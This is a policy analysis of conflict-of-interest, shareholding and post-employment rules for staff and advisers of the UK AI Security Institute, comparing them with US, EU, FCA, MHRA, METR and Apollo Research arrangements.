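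Democracy for Sale quotes the code of conduct for direct ministerial appointees as requiring them to "declare publicly" their relevant interests. DSIT's register page describes the same duty without the word "publicly". On the newsletter's reading, the department should have published Clifford's role at Hakluyt Capital, and arguably Hogarth's interests long before October 2024. DSIT could reply that the government wrote the code for the boards of public bodies and that the code fits individual advisers less well.

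### What is public about officials, researchers and secondees

DSIT publishes less about its own staff than about ministers' appointees. In its report for 2024–25, the department described a conflicts policy covering everyone who works with it, including fixed-term staff, secondees, contractors and agency workers. New starters have conflicts of interest explained to them, and a central team records declarations and advises on mitigations. Secondees and contractors therefore had to make declarations, at least for that year, but the description doesn't show whether they had to sell shares.

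The same report names four officials on DSIT's board with relevant interests. Emran Mian, who later became Permanent Secretary, would take no part in decisions about his wife's company or the biomanufacturing sector. The other entries concern relatives' jobs and academic posts. None of the board members came from the Institute's leadership, and none of the four entries mentions the official's own shares.

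For 2023–24, DSIT (2024) listed one senior official with a paid outside job, the head of a unit that helps government bodies sell their inventions. For 2024–25 it had none to report, so nobody from the Institute appeared in either year. Under *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, an outside job paid in share options would normally count, but options that an official had kept from a previous employer would not, even if they were worth far more.

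DSIT also publishes summaries of its advice on new jobs for departing staff in the two lower grades of the Senior Civil Service and their equivalents. In 2024–25 it considered five applications from staff across the department and set conditions on all five. Two came from people below those grades, and the published summaries do not cover those two cases.

Secondees are the hardest to trace. Clifford's register entry mentions an unnamed relative from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, who had recently finished a secondment to DSIT. The public learned of that secondment only because the secondee was related to Clifford.

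| Person | What the public can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (Hogarth) | Four in-scope companies, the Faculty sale, directorships and main terms | Values, sale dates and most out-of-scope holdings |
| Adviser (Clifford) | Named shareholdings, funds, most outside roles and his terms as AI Opportunities Adviser | Values and any terms for his Institute role |
| Senior official | Paid outside jobs, some advice on leaving and, for board members, relevant interests | Shares and recusals, unless the official is on the board |
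| Researcher | Name and job title for some higher-paid recruits | Declared interests and any mitigations |
| Secondee | The employer, in the few cases the Institute has announced | A full list, holdings and the terms of each secondment |

Some of the published information may now be out of date. Neither Hogarth's nor Clifford's entry shows a change after February 2025, although Clifford's terms required him to review his declaration every year. ARIA's *Register* for January 2026 still described Clifford as vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board, a post he held before later moving to Anthropic. The government has not said publicly whether the Cabinet Office, the Institute's new parent department, will keep the entries up to date.

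In December 2025, the UK government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments* made the rules for new appointees clearer. It says an appointment should not go ahead until a senior official is satisfied that there is no actual conflict and that suitable mitigations cover any perceived one. If this rule had applied in June 2023, Hogarth could not have started while waiting to sell shares that created an actual conflict, unless DSIT had removed the conflict in another way.

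## Former developer staff in senior posts, and moves to developers, 2025 to 2026

Two of the Institute's most senior technical leaders came from frontier developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. By December 2026, neither still worked at the Institute full time. Some information about Irving's equity is public because he chose to write about it, but none is public about Leung's.

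### Jade Leung

Leung held governance and policy roles at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. She would split her time between 10 Downing Street and the Institute, according to the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025).

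The adviser's job was partly about economic growth, and the AI minister later credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Anyone in that job would want good relations with the large AI companies, wherever they had worked before. For about a year, she also helped to run the body that looked for faults in those companies' models.

There appears to be no published declaration of Leung's interests, and no public statement by her or the government on whether she has owned equity in OpenAI or stayed out of tests of its models. This is not evidence about her interests either way, because she was presumably a civil servant, and departments do not publish most civil servants' declarations.

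The change of adviser reduced what the public could see. Clifford had an entry in DSIT's registers as a direct ministerial appointee, but Leung had none after she took over, probably because she was a civil servant.

At the end of September 2026 Leung stepped back from both full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She became the Institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. When the Cabinet Office announced this, it did not mention her interests or say whether the vice-chair is a ministerial appointee, as Hogarth was. If she is, the same code of conduct would apply to her, and the government would have good reason to publish an entry for her.

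The government has been a little more open about another civil servant, the managing partner of its Sovereign AI Fund. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), a short public note, confirms her recusal but doesn't list her interests. The government could have used a similar note to tell the public whether Leung worked on tests of OpenAI's models.

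Leung's name also came up in a dispute about OpenAI's exit agreements, some of which barred former employees from criticising the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed her among former employees in policy and testing jobs who might have signed such an agreement. It invited those who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so, in the hope that silence from the others would be more informative.

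Silence is weak evidence, because officials have many reasons not to comment on a forum. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed the agreements, replied that she did not know whether the people listed had ever signed one, and guessed that OpenAI had released any who had. Nothing in the post or the comments shows that Leung was bound by one.

Another former OpenAI employee commented that "several of these roles" required the holder to give up or donate equity in AI companies. The commenter did not say which roles, and the list included jobs at American agencies and a private testing organisation as well as the Institute. If the Institute's roles were among those meant, the comment would be the only public sign of a general rule on divestment for its senior staff.

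### Geoffrey Irving

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the Institute as a research director. He accepted the job in December 2023 and started in April 2024. The LessWrong post originally listed him too, but his name was removed after he replied.

Irving wrote that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. He never had vested equity in OpenAI because he left before his "cliff", the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. He was still bound by a temporary "nonsolicit" clause with Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. Such clauses commonly stop people from recruiting former colleagues. Irving did not describe the terms of his, but if it was typical, it could have limited his part in hiring from DeepMind.

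He did not mention Alphabet shares in his reply, and there seems to be no published declaration that mentions them. It is therefore unknown whether he owned any or stayed out of tests of Google's models. The Institute may have dealt with both questions privately when it hired him.

It would have been hard to keep Irving, the chief scientist, away from matters involving his former employers, Google and OpenAI. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on "safety cases", structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end, according to his own account in *Reflections on AISI*, 80% of it was spread across most of the Institute's research teams. He would have missed much of that work if he had been excluded from every discussion of either company.

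In his first few days, Irving helped to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that Google, OpenAI and other AI companies made in May 2024. The government needed someone like him who knew what such promises would mean inside a developer. He had also left one of the signatories only months earlier, which looks like a perceived conflict under the Cabinet Office's definitions, though nothing suggests that he weakened the text.

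### The arguments for and against hiring from developers

The main argument for hiring people like Irving is that they have seen models fail during training. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he said his team on DeepMind's Sparrow project had trained a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A tester who remembers this will check a safeguard on tasks the developer did not have in mind. An outsider could learn the same lesson, but probably more slowly.

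The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the Institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. This makes it hard to believe that staff who came from developers routinely protect their old companies, but they could still have a smaller bias, such as describing one company's flaws more gently than another's.

People can learn to attack a model's safeguards without having worked for a developer. The newspaper's profile features Xander Davies, who came to the Institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Other staff came from universities and the intelligence agencies. Former developer staff are most useful for judging what happens out of public view, such as how a company trains and monitors its models. This is a good reason to hire some of them, but a weaker one for filling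 most of the senior technical posts with them.

People who leave a developer may be harder on the industry than outsiders are, though critics of these hires worry about their loyalty. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that market forces constantly push companies to choose speed over caution. He had also been uneasy that his own safety research at a developer might be speeding up AI. In 2024 he told TIME that developers could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to. After leaving the Institute, he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was "now".

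A shared outlook is a more serious problem than loyalty, and Irving's experience is an example. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do was better done inside a developer. He later called this a "bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at AI companies try a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink.

The Lords committee had warned about this danger in 2024, and selling shares does not remove it. However, Irving changed his mind while working for the government.

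### The rules for people who leave

Former officials may know a company's secrets, or may have favoured a company in the hope of a job there. The Business Appointment Rules therefore let the government delay the new job, ban the person from lobbying former colleagues, or restrict what they work on. The process depends on the official's grade.

| Grade on leaving | Who handles the application | How long the rules apply |
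|---|---|---|
| Permanent Secretaries and directors general | The Civil Service Commission, which took over from ACOBA | Two years, normally with a lobbying ban throughout |
| Directors and deputy directors | The department | Two years |
| Lower grades | The department, if the new job meets certain tests | One year |

Permanent Secretaries must normally wait at least three months before starting any outside job. For everyone else, a waiting period depends on the case.

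The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) vetted the jobs that ministers and the most senior officials took after leaving office, until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over vetting for former officials, and the Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took it over for former ministers.

The closure probably made little difference to the Institute, because few if any of its staff are senior enough to have had to apply to ACOBA. De Zoete and Burnikell signed their November letter as the Institute's directors. If their titles match their grades, their own department would decide what happens when they leave, as it would for the researchers. That department, now the Cabinet Office, also needs developers to keep sharing their models voluntarily, so it would face an awkward choice if a developer wanted to hire someone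 who had just tested a competitor's models.

A researcher in a lower grade does not have to seek approval for every new job. But the criteria for needing approval include repeated official dealings with the new employer and access to its competitors' confidential information, so a tester who moved to a frontier developer would very probably need it. A waiting period works well for information that soon goes out of date. Knowing about a flaw in an unreleased model may be of little use to a competitor six months later, when the model is public and the developer has fixed the flaw. Knowledge of the Institute's testing methods stays useful for longer, and a developer that had it could prepare its models for the tests. The usual safeguard is a lasting ban on using confidential information, but a breach would be hard to detect.

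Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic is an example of an appointment with published conditions. Sunak launched the Institute as Prime Minister but was never on its staff. In its letter *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) considered his part-time post as a senior adviser. ACOBA found no sign that the job was a reward for decisions in office, because he had made none specific to Anthropic and had met the company only at group events. But it thought any approach he made to the government on the company's behalf would look like lobbying.

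ACOBA therefore told Sunak not to initiate contact with the government for Anthropic until two years after he left office. Until then, he also could not lobby or advise on government contracts, and could work only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. A separate ban on using privileged information had no end date. Anthropic agreed in writing to keep him away from lobbying, and he said he would give his pay to charity.

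The two years ran from July 2024, so the time-limited conditions covered only about the first ten months after the advice. ACOBA also relied on Sunak and Anthropic to describe the job accurately and to keep to the terms. Even so, anyone can read which risks the committee identified and what it did about each.

### Where the Institute's staff have gone

No comparable letter about anyone leaving the Institute seems to be public. Irving left in 2026 to move back to California for family reasons. He then co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on making sure superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, does what people want. He planned to keep advising the Institute.

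Resolution is not a frontier developer, so Irving's move there does not raise the usual worry about competitors' secrets. However, he told 80,000 Hours that some of Resolution's ideas might need larger experiments in partnership with developers. He could then be advising the Institute while his own organisation worked with companies the Institute tests. The terms of his advisory role are not public, so it is unclear whether they cover this.

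His interviewer, Tom Reed, had worked at the Institute on testing models before their release. Reed went to the Centre for the Governance of AI and then to 80,000 Hours.

Neither man joined a developer, but two people are too few to show where the Institute's staff usually go. Some researchers may well have gone to developers, given the difference in pay. The government publishes no list of leavers and their new employers, and its summaries of advice on new jobs leave out the grades many researchers hold. The lack of published conditions on such moves could therefore mean that few people made them, or that the department set conditions privately.

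### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The best-documented move to a developer by someone connected with the Institute is Clifford's, but the dispute it caused was about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he had chaired since July 2022. ARIA spends public money on high-risk research, much of it on AI or using AI.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). They considered whether he could still chair ARIA. In August they agreed safeguards with the interim Permanent Secretary of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which had taken over responsibility for ARIA. Under these, Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not let the company profit from what he learned as chair.

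Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. According to a press report quoted by the digital rights campaigner Jan Penfrat (2026), he was to be managing director for international affairs, leading the company's work with governments outside North America. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the job as full-time. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA while doing it.

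Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be so serious that the person would have to change roles because recusal would not be enough.

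ARIA and Anthropic defended the arrangement in statements to the news site Sifted, summarised in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA said the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust mitigations. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence like those it had with other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. It said ARIA's executives had handled them with the help of outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall" to stop information reaching him.

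This is a good answer to the suspicion that Clifford might have influenced the licence, but it is less convincing about the rest of ARIA's work. An agency that funds AI research can help or harm Anthropic without negotiating with it, for example by paying for research that makes a competitor's approach cheaper. The August recusal was meant to cover such decisions too, but it could work only if someone recognised each one in time.

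Clifford decided on 6 September to resign as chair, and announced it the next day. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as not wanting the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and both accounts may be true. Onwurah welcomed the decision but still wanted to see the government's assessments.

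Other critics objected to Clifford taking the Anthropic job at all, an objection that his resignation from ARIA did not answer. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the government's position in later arguments. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, Darling (2026) complained that British start-ups would now compete against a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion.

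The government usually deals with Brake's concern through the Business Appointment Rules. Clifford had stopped advising the Prime Minister 13 months before he joined Anthropic, so a two-year limit like Sunak's would still have applied. His new job also involved dealing with governments, which Sunak's conditions had specifically restricted. But there seems to be no published advice on Clifford's move, and it is unclear whether the government applied the rules to him as a former direct ministerial appointee.

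McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Clifford would stay at ARIA until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, and the Interim Permanent Secretary had agreed further safeguards for those weeks:

- Clifford would stay out of decisions that could affect the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford would see no papers about possible ones.
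- He would not use the chair's position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties, and raise any concerns early.
- ARIA would report to the department every two weeks on how it had used the safeguards.

The terms on confidential information continued, and now also required ARIA not to share sensitive material about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately.

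### Whether Clifford still had a role at the Institute

Onwurah's questions about Clifford concern ARIA, as does McDonald's reply, and neither mentions a role for Clifford at the Institute. The January 2026 edition of ARIA's register still listed him as vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board, but it may have been out of date, because it also listed him as the Prime Minister's adviser, a job he had left in July 2025.

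No public document shows whether Clifford still had a role at the Institute when he joined Anthropic. Leung's appointment as vice-chair of the Institute in September does not show that he had left, because his title was vice-chair of its external advisory board and the Cabinet Office did not say that she was replacing him.

Whether he was still on the advisory board matters because the Institute tests Anthropic's models, whereas ARIA only licensed them and funded research in the same field. If he was, his conflict of interest at the Institute would have been more direct than the one Parliament objected to. If he had already left, the Institute had no current conflict to manage, only the question of what he could do with what he had learned there.

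### What recusal could not cover

Clifford resigned less than a week after his new job became public, because of how the two jobs looked together. Nobody has produced evidence that he broke the terms or helped Anthropic through ARIA. The safeguards were never really tested, although The Next Web wrote that they had collapsed within five days.

Recusal is poorly suited to that kind of objection because it only keeps a person out of particular decisions, and a full-time Anthropic employee remains one in every other meeting. The public also could not see which decisions he was recused from. The government might have found the arrangement easier to defend if it had published the August terms on the day of the announcement, although Onwurah seems to have objected to his holding both jobs at all.

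The September terms also show how recusal can burden the public body. McDonald had to stop ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic, even one that Clifford knew nothing about. A useful offer from Anthropic in October would have had to wait because of who ARIA's chair was. This was tolerable for seven weeks but would be a poor way to run a research funder for years.

An equivalent ban would stop the Institute from testing a developer's models while someone from that developer held a senior Institute post. That would defeat the Institute's purpose, so it would have to reassign or remove the person instead.

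The chair's seniority was also a difficulty. McDonald relied on ARIA's chief executive to brief the board on the safeguards, and on ARIA to report their use to the department. A chief executive normally answers to the board that the chair leads. Staff may hesitate to tell the chair not to read a paper, and a chair who helps to set the agenda can influence a discussion before leaving the room. The fortnightly reports to the department were a sensible response because they gave somebody outside ARIA a chance to notice such problems.

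Recusal also doesn't remove what a person already knows. By September Clifford had spent four years reading ARIA's plans, and the letter's terms relied on him not to use that knowledge for his new employer. The Institute has the same problem with anyone who accepts a job at a developer while still testing models, because they may have read confidential results on several of that developer's competitors. It can reduce the risk by requiring staff to report serious job talks early and taking them off the relevant tests straight away. Clifford's officials had a month's notice before the announcement, but McDonald did not say when Clifford's talks with Anthropic had begun.

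McDonald was confident in the new mitigations but also asked officials to review how his department manages conflicts of interest. His letter summarised the August assessment without including it. He did not answer Onwurah's 4 September question about what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

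## How the arrangements compare with those of other testers and regulators

The Institute's closest counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a division of the Commerce Department that also tests developers' models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the Institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office has more power because it enforces the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models.

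Two UK regulators have dealt with similar conflicts of interest for much longer than the Institute has. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees banks, insurers and markets, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approves medicines for sale. Outside government, METR and Apollo Research evaluate frontier developers' models.

### Shares in the companies under test

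Under the federal conflict-of-interest statute, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, American officials can go to prison for taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest, such as shares. The interests of a spouse, a child under 18 or a business partner count as their own. Taking part includes giving advice and investigating, so a test of one company's model would probably be covered, while general research on testing methods probably would not. A UK official who worked on a matter despite such an interest would normally face only disciplinary action.

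The statute lets officials keep their shares if they stay out of the matter. They can also take part with a waiver, if the official responsible for their appointment decides in writing beforehand that the interest is too small to affect their work. Regulations exempt some small holdings, which have long included up to $15,000 of listed shares but not private ones. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, an official with $5,000 of its shares would have needed a waiver to test its models, while one with $5,000 of Alphabet shares could have tested Google's without one. The Institute has no known cut-off of this kind.

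The AI Office appears to have no published rules of its own on shares, but its officials come under the EU's Staff Regulations, which are law. The regulations bar officials from keeping or buying an interest in a company under the Commission's authority if the kind or size of the interest might impair their independence, so someone has to judge which holdings are banned. *Handling competing interests*, from the European Medicines Agency, another EU body, describes separate policies for the agency's staff, experts and board.

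The FCA bans staff from buying shares in firms it regulates, but usually not from keeping shares they already own. Under its *Employee Handbook* (2026), the ban covers everyone who works there, including secondees and contractors. Recruits may be able to keep existing shares if they declare them. They need permission from their manager and the Ethics Officer to sell, and the FCA is likely to refuse except in exceptional circumstances, probably because staff learn confidential facts about listed companies and a sale could look like insider dealing. By contrast, the Institute's first chair, Ian Hogarth, had to sell his in-scope shares or give up any gain from them.

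The FCA also has a "Control Room" that helps keep lists of who has inside information about which companies. Such lists would be more useful to the Institute now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, but no public document shows whether it keeps any.

Medicines regulators have long relied on experts who used to work in the industry. The MHRA's *Code of practice* (2022) for its expert committees accepts that many members have links to the industry, including shares from earlier jobs, and treats these as interests to be identified and managed. The Irish regulator, the HPRA, is stricter with its employees. Its *Code of conduct* bars them from having any interest in a matter under consideration and requires their annual disclosures to cover members of their households.

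Apollo Research, which does much the same work as the Institute, has the simplest rule. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), anyone Apollo considers to have a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating that company. The rule leaves room for judgement because Apollo does not define a financial interest or mention tests of competitors' models, but recruits can read it before they apply.

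### Tax relief on required sales

US officials whom the government directs to sell shares can also ask for a "certificate of divestiture", which postpones capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. One purpose is to attract and keep highly qualified staff, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

This relief may be less useful to AI researchers than it sounds, because it covers only capital gains and the tax authorities treat some profits on employee equity as ordinary income. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a Commerce Department employee who must sell shares acquired through options and gets no relief, because the gain counts as ordinary income. The Office of Government Ethics applied the same limit to an official with incentive stock options, a common form of pay at American start-ups. Officials must also get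 the certificate before they sell.

The UK seems to have no equivalent of the American relief. A recruit who sold £300,000 of shares that had cost them almost nothing would owe about £71,000 if the whole gain were subject to capital gains tax at 24%. American-style relief would let them keep that £71,000 invested until they sold the replacement investment. This would make an early sale less costly but would not compensate them for any later rise in the developer's value.

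### Past employers, secondees and future jobs

The American statute does not cover former employers, but a separate ethics regulation does. For one year after leaving a company, an official should stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part. The period is normally two years if the company gave them an unusual payment when they left for government. The longer period could apply if a developer made an exception to let a departing researcher keep unvested shares.

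The FCA has no fixed period of this kind in its handbook. Staff must declare relevant jobs from the past five years, and the manager decides what to do about each. The Institute also seems to decide case by case.

American law also counts a developer's financial interests as a tester's own once the two start negotiating a job, and continuing to test the developer's models could then be a crime. FCA staff must declare job talks with a regulated firm only when the talks reach the final stage. That would be late for the Institute's testers, because a developer's interest in hiring them could influence them well before a final interview.

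The UK and American rules differ most on secondees. UK secondees normally stay on their home organisation's payroll, whereas another section of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for a company to pay or top up an ordinary federal employee's government salary. The American ban has exceptions, including for people who serve the government without pay, so a developer could perhaps lend the government an engineer free of charge. But the conflict-of-interest statute would still apply to the engineer, and a current employer's financial interests count as the employee's own, so the engineer could not test the developer's models without a waiver.

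These rules don't determine whether someone from a developer should lead a testing body. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the US centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the change came while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that the administration had ousted Burns after four days and that many people blamed its hostility to his former employer. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that his ties to Anthropic were the reason.

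If so, the objection seems to have been to the company rather than to any shares Burns might have owned, so neither selling shares nor recusal would have resolved it. Fall resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

### What each body publishes

Senior American officials file public forms that list their assets and give a value range for each, so the public can learn roughly how much they own. The UK register does not show this for Hogarth. Other American officials in sensitive jobs file confidential forms. Anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver, although the agency may remove some information.

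The FCA publishes the shares and bonds that its board members, top executives and their close families hold in regulated firms. Its *Disclosure of Financial Interests* has entries for 18 people. Seven list a holding and 11 read "None", which shows that the person answered the question. The document names companies such as HSBC and Aviva but does not give the holdings' values. Everyone else's declarations stay confidential.

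MHRA board members declare their industry interests every year under the agency's *COI policy for the Board* (2025). The minutes record any interests declared at a meeting and whether the member took part in the discussion. This openness has led to criticism. A press report reposted by the charity Patient Safety Learning used official records to show that six board members were receiving payments from the drug industry. The report did not suggest wrongdoing, and nobody outside the agency could have raised the issue without the records.

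METR, a non-profit, tries to remove any conflict of interest, and its reports on companies disclose those that remain. This helps readers more than a register does, because they see the conflict while deciding how far to trust the finding. The Institute could do something similar without naming anyone, for example by stating in a report that no tester owned equity in the developer. METR also has institutional conflicts to manage. It takes no funding from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. The Institute is one of its funders.

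Two public bodies close to the Institute show what the UK government is willing to publish about people below board level. The first is Sovereign AI, which published a note in May 2026 on the recusal of its managing partner, Suzanne Ashman. According to the note, the Permanent Secretary agreed the mitigations, more than 60 candidates went through a five-stage competition, and ministers had no part in the decision. Without a list of her interests, readers cannot judge whether the recusal is wide enough. The case is still relevant to the Institute because Ashman is a civil servant and her fund had the same parent department as the Institute at the time.

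The second is ARIA, whose register covers its board and the programme directors who run its research programmes. ARIA promises to update the register every quarter. In January 2026 it listed outside roles for 12 of the 14 programme directors, and the other two had nothing to list. One entry shows that David Dalrymple advised the Institute without pay. For both board members and programme directors, the register leaves out personal shareholdings and relatives' interests, which they disclose to ARIA privately. A similar register for the Institute's team leaders would show who else they worked for, but not whether they owned shares in Anthropic.

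| Body | Who declares | Shares in companies it tests or oversees | A former employer's cases | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | Everyone joining the research unit | Case by case; the department can order a civil servant to sell | No known fixed period | Entries for the first chair and an adviser; almost nothing on researchers |
| US centre | Senior staff publicly, others in sensitive jobs confidentially | Allowed, but working on a matter that affects them is a crime without a waiver or exemption | Normally one year | Senior staff's assets in value ranges; waivers on request |
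| EU AI Office | Recruits and staff with a relevant interest | Banned if they might impair independence | Case by case | No known register for ordinary staff |
| FCA | Everyone, with yearly confirmation | No purchases; existing holdings usually frozen | Past five years' jobs declared; no fixed period | Holdings of the board and top executives, without values |
| MHRA (board only) | Every member, every year | Managed meeting by meeting | Managed meeting by meeting | Register and minutes |
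| METR | No detail in its published summary | Conflicts removed where possible | No period in its summary | Remaining conflicts, in its reports on companies |
| Apollo Research | No detail in its published norms | Holders stay out of that company's evaluation | No period in its norms | The rule, but not individual interests |

The Institute keeps individual researchers' shareholdings private, and no body in the table is known to publish those of its junior staff. The Institute's lack of a public rule on what happens to those shareholdings is more unusual.

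### How strict the Institute's rules should be

The FCA can fine a bank or stop it from trading, and the MHRA can keep a drug off the market. The Institute can do neither, so its testers have less direct power over a company's income. Strict rules on shareholdings could also make hiring harder for the Institute than for the FCA. Someone who joins the FCA with a few thousand pounds of bank shares loses little if the FCA freezes those shares, and if they turn down the job, there are other qualified candidates. The Institute has far fewer candidates to choose from, and an order to sell shares could cost a candidate more than the job pays.

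But the size of those holdings also makes the conflict worse. If a bank and an AI developer each lose 1% of their value, an FCA supervisor with £5,000 of shares in the bank loses £50, while a tester with £2 million of equity in the developer loses £20,000. No public evidence shows that a finding by the Institute has ever moved a developer's value by that much, but a tester might still worry that one could, particularly just before a launch.

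The FCA's rule would be a poor fit if the Institute copied it whole, because it mainly stops staff from trading on what they learn, whereas the Institute's main problem is the equity that recruits bring with them. Apollo's rule and the American statute deal with that problem directly, by keeping staff who hold equity away from the affected tests. They are also harder on a small team that tests a handful of companies, though the American system eases this by allowing waivers. A written waiver would suit the Institute, because someone would have to decide that a tester's knowledge was worth the risk and sign the decision.

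The shortage of specialists is a good argument against forcing people to sell their shares, but a weak one against asking every tester for a yearly declaration or publishing the rules. The research funder UKRI requires staff in higher-risk roles, such as those handling grants and contracts, to file a form even if they have nothing to declare, according to its *Conflicts of interests*. Testing a developer's unreleased model seems at least as sensitive as that work. Apollo publishes its rule on financial interests, even though it presumably recruits from much the same small field as the Institute.

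Strict rules on personal interests do not make a testing body independent, either. Staff at the US centre face criminal penalties for conflicts of interest. Yet according to ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, and former officials said the government had recently asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence.

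### Which differences come from law

The Institute cannot adopt some of the American arrangements on its own, because only Parliament could make it a crime to test a model while owning the developer's shares, or give tax relief on required sales. The EU's ban on certain holdings is also law, although the UK government can already order a civil servant to sell. Data protection law limits what the Institute can publish about named junior staff, but does not prevent it from publishing its rules or anonymous totals.

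Most of the other differences are matters of choice. The FCA's share rules are in a non-contractual part of its handbook, but they are compulsory and a breach can lead to dismissal. The Institute's parent department could set similar rules for its staff without new legislation. It could also adopt the American one-year limit on work involving a former employer, though that would cover half of a typical 24-month appointment. The department could refuse secondees still paid by a developer, or keep them away from all developers' models.

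A ban on buying shares in frontier developers would be the easiest rule to copy, since nobody would have to sell shares to take the job. It would have achieved little while OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and few people could buy their shares, but testers have been able to buy Anthropic shares easily since November 2026.
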